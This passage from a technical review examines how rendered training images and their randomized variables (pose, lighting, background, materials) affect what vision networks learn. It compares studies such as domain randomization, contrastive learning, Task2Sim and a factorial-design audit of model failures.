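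Images that look more like photographs don't necessarily train a network better, and Pasios did not train one on the repainted images. Two other studies trained networks on repainted images. Károly and Galambos (2025), in *A Scalable Pipeline Combining Procedural 3D Graphics and Guided Diffusion*, trained networks to outline mushrooms in photographs. They report that repainted renderings gave better results than renderings with carefully hand-made materials and lighting. But according to Malizia and colleagues, the repainted images did no better than plain renderings when Károly and Galambos tested on photographs they had taken themselves. The generator also sometimes added mushrooms without labels, which taught the networks to miss real ones.

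Malizia and colleagues trained a detector to find landmines in vegetation. A language model that can process images wrote a program for a rough 3D scene based on one photograph of the site, and the researchers set the sun's strength from the average brightness of a few such photographs. They rendered 1,000 images with mines in known positions, then used an image generator adapted to the photographs to repaint the images. A setting α controlled how much the generator could change the mines, from 0, which kept their rendered pixels, to 1, which let the generator repaint them completely.

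The same 1,000 renderings were used for every value of α, so the positions of the mines and the plants covering them did not change. With complete repainting, the mines disappeared into the vegetation. With light repainting, the detector found more mines of the rarer type than when the mines kept their original pixels. This may be because light repainting gives a mine some of the colour and shading of its surroundings, which a pasted object lacks. But it also changes the mine's texture, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes.

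The best detectors matched or exceeded one trained on a larger set of labelled photographs from a different site. However, all the rendered images came from a single 3D scene, so the images the researchers set aside to monitor training had the same background as the rest. A detector's accuracy on those images did not predict how well it did on photographs from the real site.

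## What networks learn about variables they are not trained to report

When a network is trained only to report an object's distance, the object's category, pose and position still vary across the training images. This variation could make the network encode those variables better. To judge the distance of mugs, lamps and lorries, a network needs filters that detect all their outlines, and a probe could use the same filters to tell mugs from lamps. The variation could instead make the network ignore those variables. The correct distance doesn't depend on whether the object is a mug or a lamp, so training should remove any difference between the activations for mugs and lamps that makes the distance estimate less accurate. People who randomise backgrounds rely on this second effect.

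### One category, or every object in the centre

Xie and colleagues tested the two predictions with ResNet-18 networks. Each network had one target, which was distance, position (the sideways and vertical offsets), rotation or category. Some networks trained on TDW-117, in which everything varies. Others trained on sets of the same size, 1.3 million images, in which one non-target variable hardly changed. To hold category constant, they used 3D models from a single category instead of 117. To hold position constant, they pointed the camera at the object's centre and left out the random turn, so every object appeared in the middle of the frame.

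They trained networks from six random starts in each condition, froze them, and fitted probes for the non-target variable to one layer after another. All the probes used the same 2,000 test images, in which everything varied. Probes should work better on the networks trained with full variation if variation helps a network encode a variable, and worse if it makes the network invariant to that variable.

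Probes worked better in the middle layers. Networks trained on distance, position or rotation encoded category better after training on 117 categories than on one. Networks trained on distance, rotation or category encoded position better when the training objects appeared all over the frame. Xie and colleagues also probed untrained networks for category, and networks trained on spatial targets usually did much better. In the early and middle layers, category was about as easy to decode from the networks trained on spatial targets as from networks trained to name objects.

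Xie and colleagues write that the size of the effect still needs study. Its statistical significance is also a little uncertain. Each condition has 30 scores, from five probes on each of six networks, but probes on the same network are not independent, so a test that treats all 30 scores as independent overstates the certainty. However, the effect went in the same direction for every combination of target and non-target variable, which is unlikely to happen by chance alone.

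The last two layers of the networks trained to name objects were the exception. Position was harder to decode from them after training with varied positions, so the variation made these layers more invariant to position.

The design of ResNet-18 may explain why this happens so late. In its last convolutional layers, each of 512 filters produces a grid of activations, and the location of the large values shows where the object is. The next layer replaces each grid with its average. After that, the network keeps information about position only if some filters respond more strongly to objects on one side of the frame than the other. When every object is centred, training creates no pressure to remove these lopsided filters. When objects appear everywhere, a lopsided filter would change the category scores as the object moved, so training should even out its responses. Training a network to predict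 rotation creates pressure to keep lopsided filters, because the target depends partly on where the object is in the frame.

### Similar activations until the late layers

Xie and colleagues used CKA to compare the activations of networks trained on the same images with different targets. In the early and middle layers, the activations were very similar, often as similar as those of two networks trained on the same target from different random starts. They diverged in the last group of convolutional layers, and the networks trained on rotation diverged most.

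Reporting rotation probably makes unusual demands on a network, because the network has to distinguish views that a network trained to name objects should treat alike. Xie and colleagues also found that the scores of rotation networks varied widely across random starts, so part of the divergence may come from unstable training.

They attribute the similarity to the training images, in which every variable changes. Training on such images may give all the networks activations from which any of the variables can be estimated. In support of this, they found that networks trained with full variation were usually more similar to networks trained directly on the variable in question than networks trained with less variation were. For example, the activations of distance networks were closer to those of category networks when the distance networks were trained on 117 categories than when they were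 trained on one.

That comparison has a weakness because the category networks were trained on the same images as the distance networks trained on 117 categories. Shared training images could make networks similar in many ways that have nothing to do with category.

### Is the variable learned, or are the features just richer?

In the paper, Xie and colleagues conclude that most of their observations fit the idea that variation helps networks represent non-target variables. In the slides for their talk, they make the stronger claim that as a network learns one task, "it simultaneously learns the structure of the world." The results also fit a less interesting explanation, that more varied images may simply produce better all-purpose filters, which make everything easier to decode.

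The category experiment can't rule this out, because limiting the images to one category also removes nearly all the 3D models. With a typical category of five models, a network would train on about 260,000 images of each object, instead of 2,400 images of each of 548, and on far fewer shapes, materials and textures. The test images also favour the networks trained with full variation. Xie and colleagues describe holding back images for testing but don't mention holding back 3D models, so those networks had probably trained on every object in the test.

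The position experiment is better controlled because both sets use the same 3D models and scenes. But the networks trained on centred objects had never processed objects near the edge of the frame, and most test objects were off-centre. Their activations for these images may be less orderly in general, which could make position harder to decode for reasons unrelated to how they encode it.

As a control, Xie and colleagues could fit probes for every variable to their existing networks. If training with varied positions improved the decoding of position but not of category, rotation or skybox, that would suggest that the networks had learned something about position in particular. If all the variables became easier to decode by similar amounts, richer features would be the better explanation.

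As a stronger control, the researchers could add unrelated variation by keeping every object centred but giving it random surface colours, then check whether position becomes easier to decode. If random colours helped as much as random positions, variation in position would not be the cause of the improvement. For category, they would need to keep the number of 3D models equal, for example by comparing 100 chairs with 100 objects from 100 categories, and test on objects that neither network had trained on. Even then the result might be ambiguous, because category is a human grouping of shapes, and a network that never receives category labels can only learn the differences in shape and surface that the grouping depends on.

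The existing results are evidence against the prediction of invariance, at least for the middle layers, where added variation never made the networks worse at encoding the variable. They don't show that variation in a variable causes a network to encode it.

Linear probes can show that a network's activity contains information about a variable, but not that the network uses it. Thorat, Aldegheri and Kietzmann (2021) addressed this question in *Category-orthogonal object features guide information processing in recurrent neural networks*. They trained networks to name digits and items of clothing in cluttered pictures, with the object's location, orientation and size each taking one of two values. The networks were recurrent, so later layers sent signals back to earlier ones, and they processed each picture four times. Linear probes for location, orientation and size averaged 65.2 percent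 accuracy on the first pass and 84.9 percent on the fourth, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Thorat and colleagues then replaced the feedback signals with those from a picture in which one variable, such as location, had the other value. As a control, they changed the signals by the same amount in a random direction. The swapped signals lowered naming accuracy more than the random changes did, so the networks used location, and to some extent orientation and size, to name the object. Location probably helped them filter out clutter, which faded from the input over the four passes.

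### When training suppresses irrelevant features

An earlier study, Hermann and Lampinen's *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), found the opposite effect. They trained networks to report the shape, colour or texture in pictures of flat shapes, where the three features varied independently. They then fitted linear probes for all three features to the upper layers and compared the results with those from untrained networks.

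Untrained networks set a high baseline for decoding. Colour could be decoded perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, shape less accurately, and texture least accurately. Training the network to report one of these features made that feature easier to decode, unless decoding was already perfect. The other two became harder to decode than in the untrained network, though accuracy stayed above chance.

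Both results can be true because they come from different comparisons. Hermann and Lampinen always varied the features and compared trained networks with untrained ones. Xie and colleagues compared networks trained with more variation to networks trained with less. A network trained on varied positions could encode position better than one trained on centred objects and still encode it worse than an untrained network. Xie and colleagues do not report a comparison with untrained networks for position. Hermann and Lampinen also probed only the upper layers, which is where Xie and colleagues found invariance.

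The results for category do differ, since Xie and colleagues found that spatial training usually made category much easier to decode than in an untrained network. The difference may come from how the variables relate to the task. A network can identify a texture without using the object's colour, but it can hardly estimate an object's rotation without analysing its shape, and shape reveals category. An untrained network also encodes colour so well that training can only preserve or reduce that information, whereas it encodes category poorly. The training sets differed in size too, with 3,430 images for Hermann and Lampinen and 1.3 million for Xie and colleagues.

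Hermann and Lampinen also varied how often other features matched the target. When a feature matched it in half of the images, for example, the networks still suppressed that feature, and the amount of suppression hardly changed until the match reached about 90 percent. When two features always matched the label, the networks represented one much more strongly than the other, with colour ahead of shape and shape ahead of texture. The features ranked in the same order by how easily they could be decoded before training. The other feature sometimes became harder to decode than in the untrained network, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

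Their comparisons between networks also suggest caution about the CKA results. They used representational similarity analysis, which measures how different each pair of images is within a network and correlates these differences between networks. In the upper layers, networks trained on different features resembled each other less than they resembled untrained networks. In a separate experiment on strings of ones and zeros, a network trained to report both an easy and a difficult feature looked almost the same as one trained only on the easy feature. High similarity between the TDW networks could likewise reflect a few easily extracted properties that they all share.

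### Contrastive training

The networks so far learned from labels, which put no direct pressure on the activations for non-target variables. Contrastive training does put pressure on them. For each image, the program makes two versions, called views, and the loss rewards the network for producing similar activations for the two views of one image and different activations for different images. A common form of the loss for a view *a* is

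loss = −log [ exp(sim(*a*, *a*′)/τ) / Σ<sub>*b*</sub> exp(sim(*a*, *b*′)/τ) ]

where *a*′ is the other view of the same image, the sum runs over the second views of all the images in the batch, including *a*′, sim is the cosine similarity of the activations, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes similar from dissimilar pairs.

The cup and teapot from the earlier table show how contrastive training differs from training on labels. A classifier names all four images correctly with either the erased or the factorized code. For contrastive training, suppose the front and side of each object are its two views, and τ is 1. With the erased code, the cup's two views are encoded identically, and the loss is 0.13. With the factorized code, its views become (5, 5) and (5, −5), which are at right angles, so their similarity is zero and the loss rises to 0.31. Contrastive training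 therefore favours the code that discards the angle.

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, proved a general version of this. They call the scene variables that the two views share "content" and those that can differ "style". Their simplified loss is the average squared distance between the activations for the two views, minus the entropy of the activations, which is larger when they are more spread out. A function that minimises the distance can't depend on style, or the two views would sometimes produce different activations. A function that maximises the entropy can't discard content, because doing so would leave the activations less spread out. At the minimum, the activations contain all the content and no style. The proof assumes unlimited data, perfect optimisation, an image from which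 every scene variable can be recovered, and views in which every style variable sometimes changes.

They tested the theory on rendered images of seven kinds of object, including a teapot, a cow and a dragon, with known positions, rotations and colours. In some experiments they made the second view by changing variables in the renderer, and in others by cropping the finished image or distorting its colours, as most researchers do with photographs. In each case they trained a ResNet-18 and tried to predict each variable from the network's eight outputs. In the table, the class score is the share of objects named correctly, and the rest are *R*² values from a nonlinear regression.

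| Difference between the two views | Class | Object position | Object rotation | Background colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours changed in the renderer | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Positions changed in the renderer | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| Rotations changed in the renderer | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.97 |
| Image colours distorted | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Image cropped to a small part | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
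| Image cropped and colours distorted | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.02 |

Changing a variable in the renderer generally made the network discard information about it. The score for background colour fell from 0.97 to zero when the two views differed in colour. Among the renderer experiments, the score for object position was lowest when the views differed in position, although the position scores varied a lot between random starts. Editing images had less predictable effects. With small crops alone, the network could have matched the two views by their background colour, and it classified the object no better than chance. It retained the object's class only when cropping and colour distortion were combined.

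The results only partly match the theory that networks keep whatever the two views share. Rotation scored about 0.3 when it was the same in both views, and the colour of the spotlight scored zero when only positions or rotations differed. In a simulation with plain numbers, von Kügelgen and colleagues found that style scored 0.07 when it was independent of content but 0.80 when it depended on content. A network can therefore seem to encode a variable it has discarded if the variables it kept help to predict the discarded one. Class partly determines rotation in the rendered images, which may account for the scores of about 0.3. Drawing every variable independently, as in TDW-117, avoids this problem.

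In *Time to augment self-supervised visual representation learning*, Aubret, Ernst and colleagues (2022) tested changes that image editing can't make, such as showing the other side of an object. They used TDW to simulate an infant playing in a house with about 4,000 toys in 105 categories. The infant turns a toy, brings it nearer or turns towards another part of the house while holding it, and the network learns to match successive images. For comparison, they trained other networks on images from the same play sessions, but made each pair by editing a single image.

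A linear classifier on the network's activations identified the categories of new toys with 32.8 percent accuracy after training with edited pairs, 36.9 percent with successive views, and 53.7 percent with successive views plus colour edits. On ToyBox, a set of real videos of people handling objects, accuracy was 31.3 percent with edited pairs, 18.9 percent with successive views, and 37.8 percent with the combination. Aubret and colleagues suspect that successive views alone don't teach networks to ignore colour.

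Moving to new surroundings more often while holding a toy raised category accuracy in the original house and in three new ones, and made probes for the background less accurate. Turning the toys faster, so that paired views differed more, also raised category accuracy. But it made the network worse at recognising individual toys, probably because the network discarded details visible from only one side.

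Both kinds of training use images of similar scenes, so the pairing must account for most of the difference. Whether a network ignores a varying background therefore depends on both the variation and how the loss treats it.

### Keeping a variable without letting it interfere

Some training methods push the other way. *VJEPA* (2026) contains a proof that a network trained to reconstruct its input has to encode nuisances. If an image consists of a signal *s* and a nuisance *n*, the score for reconstructing it from the activations *Z* splits into two terms:

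log *p*(*s*, *n* | *Z*) = log *p*(*s* | *Z*) + log *p*(*n* | *s*, *Z*)

A network can raise the last term only by encoding information about the nuisance variable. This fits the gloss experiment by Storrs and colleagues, in which networks trained to predict pixels encoded lighting better than networks trained on labels.

Large networks trained without pose labels also keep a lot of information about pose. On fully visible photographs, *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (2026) reports that probes for pose had an *R*² of 0.95 to 0.99 at the output layers of DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and MAE. The DINOv2 result is surprising because its training rewards agreement between different crops of one photograph. But that reward applies to extra layers that users normally discard, which may be why the layers they keep can still encode pose. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) found information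 about viewing direction in the text-to-image model PixArt-α. On new scenes, after subtracting the average activations along each camera path, a decoder's average error was 5.9 degrees with activations from a middle block and 17.8 degrees with the input features.

Networks seldom discard all information about nuisance variables unless training penalises them for keeping it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tested networks that first predict human-named concepts, such as a bird's wing colour, and then predict a label from those concepts. Two of these designs could retain more information about nuisance variables than ordinary networks. Only the design with an explicit penalty on extra information removed it consistently.

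A network may not need to discard information about nuisance variables to classify images well. Kirti and Zylberberg (2026), in *Signal-Noise Factorization Isolates Nuisance Variation into Removable Subspaces*, added a penalty that discourages images of one class from varying along the directions that separate the classes. The network can still encode a nuisance along other directions, as in the factorized code for the cup and teapot. Kirti and Zylberberg trained ResNet-18 networks to identify blood cells in microscope images, then tested them on images with blur, altered brightness and other distortions. On clean images, accuracy was 97.4 percent with the penalty and 97.8 percent without it. On distorted images, the penalty raised average accuracy from 57.9 to 61.0 percent. Removing the main directions in which the distortions moved the activations raised accuracy substantially again.

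## Which variables to vary, and how much

A renderer can vary dozens of quantities, so whoever writes the script has to choose which to vary and how widely. The simplest policy is to vary all of them. A more selective one is to vary only what suits the downstream task. Researchers can also test an existing model, find out which variables cause its errors, and render images to correct them. The drawback of varying more is always that a fixed number of images has to cover more combinations.

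### Varying everything

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, introduced domain randomization as a way to train a robot's vision without photographs. They used a crude renderer and did not try to make its images realistic, arguing that with enough variation in them, "the real world may appear to the model as just another variation".

*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) puts the argument in mathematical form. An image *o*(*x*, *e*) depends on a relevant property *x*, such as an object's pose, and on an irrelevant one *e*, such as its texture, which the program draws independently of *x*. Training reduces the average loss

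E<sub>*e*</sub> E<sub>*x*</sub> E<sub>*y*|*x*,*e*</sub> [ℓ(*o*(*x*, *e*), *y*)]

where *y* is the label and ℓ measures the error. If *y* doesn't depend on *e*, training favours predictions that ignore *e*. The activations may still encode *e*, as the previous section showed. The formula also covers only the values of *e* that the program draws, so the method relies on real textures and lights being similar enough to some of the random ones.

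Tobin and colleagues generated each training image with new positions and textures for the objects on a table, up to ten distractor objects, new textures for the surroundings, new lights, and a new camera position, angle and field of view. The textures were plain colours, gradients and chequered patterns. A convolutional network trained on these images located simple blocks in 480 webcam pictures with an average error of about 1.5 centimetres, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres on rendered images. A robot using these estimates picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

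When Tobin and colleagues left out the distractors during training, the error on real pictures with distractors rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres. Keeping the camera in one position during training raised the error from 1.3 to 2.0 centimetres for an object alone on the table. They also reduced the number of different texture sets while keeping 10,000 training images, and accuracy dropped sharply below 1,000 sets. The lights changed only when the textures did, so part of that drop may come from less varied lighting.

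Tobin and colleagues knew roughly what the robot's camera would show, so they varied some things very little. They kept the simulated camera within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 centimetres around a point that roughly matched the real camera's position, and changed its angle by at most 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. They kept the table's height fixed because the network had to work from a single picture taken by an uncalibrated camera.

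Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues (2018), in *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data*, applied domain randomization to a harder task, finding cars in street photographs. They scattered up to 14 cars and various geometric shapes through each scene, covered the cars in random photographs, lit them with 1 to 12 point lights and placed the result over another random photograph. They trained each of three detectors twice, once on 100,000 of these images and once on 2,500 images from Virtual KITTI, a rendered copy of the streets in the test photographs. The random images gave higher average precision for two detectors (71.5 against 64.6, and 46.3 against 36.1) and slightly lower for the third (78.1 against 79.7). The random set was 40 times as large, so the result doesn't show that randomness is better than realism at equal size. The detectors trained on random images were also less precise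 than those trained on Virtual KITTI when they had to find nearly every car. Tremblay and colleagues suspect this is because random placement never produces patterns such as a row of parked cars.

When one kind of variation was removed or reduced at a time, the score fell from 73.7 to 67.6 with a fixed light, to 69.0 without random textures on the cars, and to 71.5 with half as many textures. Leaving out the geometric shapes lowered it by only about one point, which may be within the normal difference between two training runs.

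More recent work draws variables from physically plausible ranges. Araya-Martinez, Tom and colleagues (2026), in *SynthRender and I-AsSET*, use this guided randomization to train detectors for small industrial parts such as screws and washers. Instead of leaving the parts floating at random, their program drops them and simulates gravity until they settle. It also changes how often each brightness occurs. If *u* runs from 0 to 1 over the image set, the brightness of the lights is

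*E* = *E*<sub>max</sub> *u*<sup>γ</sup>

With γ = 2, half of the images get less than a quarter of the maximum light, compared with a quarter of them if brightness is uniform between zero and the maximum. This value was chosen because industrial cameras are usually set for moderate light, and uniform brightness would produce too many overexposed pictures.

In tests on photographs from three industrial settings, gravity, this brightness schedule, random light colours and random materials all helped consistently. Araya-Martinez and colleagues conclude that how the variation is constructed can matter more than the number of images. They started with the camera's distance and elevation matched to the real setting, as Tobin and colleagues had done. So even people who "vary everything" use what they know about the task to set the ranges.

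### Choosing variables for the task

In *Curating Synthetic Data for Task-Specific Visual Perception*, Sinha, Kühn and Weinmann (2026) argue that training images for specialised systems should be designed around the task, and that which images to generate matters more than how many. In one example, for a strawberry-picking system, the 3D strawberries vary in shape, size, hue and the way light scatters beneath the skin, and other objects partly hide them. Choosing these variations takes expert knowledge. They also test different mixtures of rendered and real images for detecting surface defects, but those tests don't compare carefully designed renderings with indiscriminate ones.

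Mishra, Panda and colleagues (2021), in *Task2Sim*, made that comparison and automated the choice. They first pretrained ResNet-50 networks on sets of 100,000 TDW images from 237 classes. The first set varied only the objects' pose, and each later set added one more variable. They tested the frozen networks with linear probes on satellite images (EuroSAT), photographed house numbers (SVHN), hand-drawn sketches (Sketch) and close-ups of textures (DTD). The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly.

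| Variables that change | EuroSAT | SVHN | Sketch | DTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 87.0 | 28.5 | 37.9 | 37.4 |
| + lighting | 88.6 | 32.4 | 38.8 | 40.3 |
| + blur | 90.2 | 35.6 | 35.5 | 37.7 |
| + materials | 84.5 | 44.8 | 30.8 | 38.5 |
| + background | 80.4 | 29.9 | 14.6 | 32.4 |

The best row differs between tasks. Random materials improve results on house numbers, perhaps because digits appear in any colour on any surface, but worsen them on sketches and satellite images. Random backgrounds lower all four scores. But the order in which the variables were added affects the results. Random backgrounds were added last, when everything else already varied, and they might do less harm to a set in which only pose varies.

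The Task2Sim system predicts a good combination from a numerical description of the downstream task. To make the description, the program takes a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, trains only its last layer on the task, and estimates how strongly each weight affects the answers:

*F*<sub>*i*</sub> = E[(∂ log *p*(*y*|*x*) / ∂*w*<sub>*i*</sub>)²]

Here *p*(*y*|*x*) is the probability the network gives to label *y* for image *x*, and *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is a weight. These values form the diagonal of the network's Fisher information matrix and yield a list of 9,600 numbers that describes the task.

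A small network with two hidden layers converts the list into eight probabilities, one for each variable that the program can switch on or off. The variables are the object's rotation, its distance, the intensity, colour and direction of the main light, focus blur, the background, and the object's materials. When a variable is on, it changes at random from image to image. When rotation is off, every object appears in its canonical pose.

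During training, the program draws a setting for each switch, pretrains a ResNet-50 on 40,000 images rendered with those settings, and tests the result on the downstream task. To save time it uses a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a test image according to the five training images with the most similar activations. The accuracy of this classifier is the reward *R*. The program can't calculate how a slightly different probability would have changed the accuracy, because the rendering and pretraining lie in between. It therefore uses a rule from reinforcement learning, called REINFORCE:

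change in weights ∝ [*R*(*a*) − *R*(*ν*)] × ∇ Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log *π*<sub>*i*</sub>(*a*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Here *a* is the settings tried, *ν* is the settings to which the small network currently gives the highest probability, and *π*<sub>*i*</sub>(*a*<sub>*i*</sub>) is the probability it gave to the setting tried for variable *i*. If the tried settings lead to 31 percent accuracy and the most likely ones to 28, the bracket equals 3 and the update makes the tried settings more likely. If the tried settings do worse, the update makes them less likely. After each update, the program makes five more that favour the best settings found so far for the task.

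Eight switches allow only 2⁸ = 256 combinations, and Mishra and colleagues rendered all 256 image sets in advance. They could therefore have pretrained a network on every set and chosen the best one for each task. The small network is useful for new tasks, because it can predict the settings from the task's description alone. Computing that description takes only a tenth of the new task's labelled images, with no loss of accuracy.

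Mishra and colleagues trained Task2Sim on 12 downstream tasks and tested it on eight others. The next table gives the average accuracy after fine-tuning. Every row except the first is for pretraining on 100,000 images from 237 classes.

| Pretraining images | 12 seen tasks | 8 unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9 | 76.9 |
| All eight variables on | 68.5 | 78.2 |
| Each variable on or off at random | 72.2 | 83.5 |
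| Settings from Task2Sim | 76.9 | 88.8 |
| ImageNet photographs | 77.6 | 87.8 |

Task2Sim's rewards were test accuracies on the seen tasks, so the unseen tasks are the fairer test. On those, Task2Sim beat domain randomization by more than ten points and did slightly better than pretraining on an equal number of ImageNet photographs. With 40,000 images, domain randomization did worse than no pretraining (63.0 against 64.9 on the seen tasks). Switching variations on and off at random also beat switching them all on, possibly because it leaves the background fixed half the time.

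Task2Sim chose mostly the same settings across tasks. It usually used a single pose, varied the light's intensity, and kept materials fixed except on the house-number task. On a bird-species classification task, it kept the light's colour constant. This makes sense, because colour distinguishes many birds and a network trained under lights of every colour might learn to ignore it. Measured by CKA, networks trained on Task2Sim's images also had activations closer to those of an ImageNet-trained network than networks trained with domain randomization did, mainly in the later layers.

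The advantage of selecting variables shrinks as the image set grows. After fine-tuning, Task2Sim stayed ahead of domain randomization up to 500,000 images, but domain randomization matched it at 1 million. With linear probes, domain randomization stopped improving before it caught up. TDW had 2,322 usable 3D models at the time, so each model appears about 43 times in 100,000 images and about 430 times in 1 million. Mishra and colleagues suggest that with enough images a network learns to tolerate variation the downstream task doesn't need, and that with more categories, domain randomization would need more images to catch up.

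Both methods also improved with more 3D models per category. At its best, Task2Sim scored 79.1 percent on the seen tasks and 91.5 percent on the unseen tasks. A somewhat larger CLIP network, pretrained on far more images, scored 77.3 percent and 91.6 percent.

### Fixing one variable at a time

Task2Sim changes eight variables together and measures the effect on other tasks. Tang and Jia (2023), in *A New Benchmark*, instead fixed one variable at a time and tested the networks on new images from the same renderer. They used ten object classes from ShapeNet, a public collection of 3D models. The camera always points at the object and can be anywhere around it, 0.8 to 2.4 units away. One point light is 1 to 7 units from a fixed point, at an elevation of 15 to 70 degrees. The object gets random materials, and the program places the rendering over a random background. Light and background therefore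 vary independently, unlike in TDW.

Each training set has 120,000 images, and every network is a ResNet-50 trained from scratch. One test set has the full variation, and the other has the same variation but no backgrounds. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly, as a range where Tang and Jia tried several fixed values.

| Training images | Full variation | No backgrounds |
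|---|---|---|
| Everything varied | 87.6 | 78.6 |
| Light in one place or a narrower range | 86.5–87.1 | 76.0–78.8 |
| Mix of three distances | 87.1 | 77.6 |
| One distance | 68.8–80.8 | 58.0–72.2 |
| One material | 50.3–79.6 | 46.8–68.8 |
| One camera position | 24.6–33.8 | 26.6–33.1 |
| No background | 17.7 | 94.8 |

Training at three distances works almost as well as training over a continuous range, so a network doesn't need to see every value of a variable to handle the values in between. When a variable is fixed at a single value, the choice of value also matters. Metal gives 79.6 percent and plastic 50.3 percent, and the middle distance is much better than the nearest.

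Tang and Jia's conclusion that the background matters most and the light least depends on their test images, which vary in exactly the ways that full randomization does. If the camera can be anywhere in the test, a network trained from one position will do badly. The light varies within a modest range, so fixing it in training causes little mismatch. On street photographs, where real light varies a great deal, fixing the light lowered Tremblay and colleagues' score by six points. The background row compares random backgrounds with none at all, so it doesn't show how many backgrounds are needed.

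The table doesn't show how many images the full variation requires. Tang and Jia tested this by training networks on 12.8 million images without repeating any, and comparing them with networks that went through the same 120,000 images about 107 times. All were trained for 200,000 steps. Without repetition, accuracy on new images with full variation rose from 87.6 to 98.2 percent for ResNet-50, from 66.1 to 90.2 for Mixer-B, which has neither convolutions nor attention, and from 68.5 to 76.3 for a vision transformer. Accuracy on photographs rose much less, as the next section discusses.

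On test images without backgrounds, the ResNet-50 trained on repeated images scored 78.6 percent, while the one trained on fresh images scored 96.4. When Tang and Jia also strongly cropped and recoloured the fresh training images, accuracy was marginally higher without backgrounds (96.5 percent) than with them (96.3). They take this as evidence that the networks had not learned to recognise objects by their surroundings. The result is consistent with this, but the program chose backgrounds independently of the class, so there was hardly any link between the two for the networks to learn. The extra images probably taught the networks to separate an object from whatever lies behind it.

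### Diagnosing the model first

Tang and Jia had to train a new network for every row of their table. Someone who already has a trained model can instead render test images, see which variables affect its errors, and render training images to correct those errors. Sarkar's *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (2026) bases such a procedure on the statistical theory of experimental design.

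Sarkar distinguishes two faults. In a coverage gap, the training images lack some values of a variable, such as rear views of cars, and the model fails on those values. In a shortcut, the model relies on a nuisance variable, such as the background, though any nuisance variable can be involved. For a coverage gap, Sarkar renders varied images that include the missing values. For a shortcut, he renders pairs of images that differ only in the nuisance variable, and adds a penalty to the loss when the two produce different activations.

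Testing every combination of five variables with two values each takes 2⁵ = 32 images. A fractional factorial design uses only a subset of these. In Sarkar's version, variables A, B and C take all eight combinations of their low and high values, D is high when A and B match, and E is high when A and C match.

| Image | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | + | + |
| 2 | + | − | − | − | − |
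| 3 | − | + | − | − | + |
| 4 | + | + | − | + | − |
| 5 | − | − | + | + | − |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | + |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | − |
| 8 | + | + | + | + | + |

Each variable is high in four images and low in four, and within each group every other variable is also balanced. Comparing the average error of the two groups therefore shows the effect of one variable without interference from the separate effects of the others. But because A and B determine D, the design can't distinguish an effect of D from a joint effect of A and B. Avoiding this confusion would take more than eight images, although Sarkar describes the design as free of it.

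To decide whether a variable matters, Sarkar uses analysis of variance. He groups the images by the variable's value and calculates

*F* = [Σ<sub>*g*</sub> *n*<sub>*g*</sub>(*m*<sub>*g*</sub> − *m*)² / (*G* − 1)] / [Σ<sub>*g*</sub> Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (ℓ<sub>*gi*</sub> − *m*<sub>*g*</sub>)² / (*N* − *G*)]

where ℓ<sub>*gi*</sub> is the model's loss on image *i* in group *g*, *m*<sub>*g*</sub> is the group's average loss, *m* is the overall average, *n*<sub>*g*</sub> is the number of images in the group, *G* is the number of groups and *N* is the number of images. If the variable makes no difference, *F* is about 1. Larger values mean that the groups' averages differ by more than the scatter within the groups would explain.

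Sarkar tested the method on dSprites, a set of simple pictures of squares, ellipses and hearts, and built both faults into the training set. Squares always appeared on the left, ellipses in the middle and hearts on the right, and only 5 of the 40 orientations occurred. A small network trained to name the shapes got all of these images right, but only 49.9 percent of a balanced test set, where guessing would get 33.3 percent.

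Sarkar's audit used 5,000 images that covered all the variables evenly, so the eight-image design remains untested. *F* was 45.9 for orientation, which correctly indicated the coverage gap. For horizontal position, the planted shortcut, *F* was only 2.1, which was statistically significant but lower than the 5.8 for size, where Sarkar had planted no fault.

The shortcut barely shows up because of how *F* is calculated. Suppose a network names shapes by position alone, calling every shape on the left a square and every shape on the right a heart. Its average loss is the same everywhere, so *F* is about 1, even though position determines every answer. The shortcut only becomes visible when the analysis considers shape and position together. Sarkar acknowledges that the method tests one variable at a time and that joint effects may need a larger analysis. Such an analysis seems essential for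 detecting shortcuts, since a shortcut is by definition a link between a nuisance variable and the label.

After the audit, Sarkar added 3,000 images: 2,000 with varied orientations and 1,000 in pairs that differed only in horizontal position. Accuracy rose to 79.0 percent with ordinary training and 75.1 percent with the extra penalty on the pairs. Adding 3,000 images drawn uniformly from all combinations instead raised it to 85.1 percent. Sarkar calls this an ideal reference because the uniform images follow the same distribution as the test. That description is fair for a model that will face unknown conditions, but anyone with a renderer can sample uniformly, so uniform sampling is also the baseline that images chosen from an audit need to outperform.

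In a second experiment, the model had to label every pixel in rendered-style scenes of three objects. Training with the penalty reduced *F* for background complexity from 89.8 to 9.8, but *F* rose from 2.2 to 134.5 for camera angle and from 10.3 to 97.6 for light intensity. Sarkar calls this sensitivity transfer and suggests that the network began relying on other nuisance variables when it could no longer use the background. These increases may exaggerate the problem, because *F* is a ratio that can rise when the scatter within groups shrinks, and by then the model labelled almost every pixel correctly. Its overlap with the true labels rose from 0.948 to 0.998, where 1 is perfect. Training on the same targeted images without the penalty did slightly better, at 0.9995, and uniform sampling reached 1.000.

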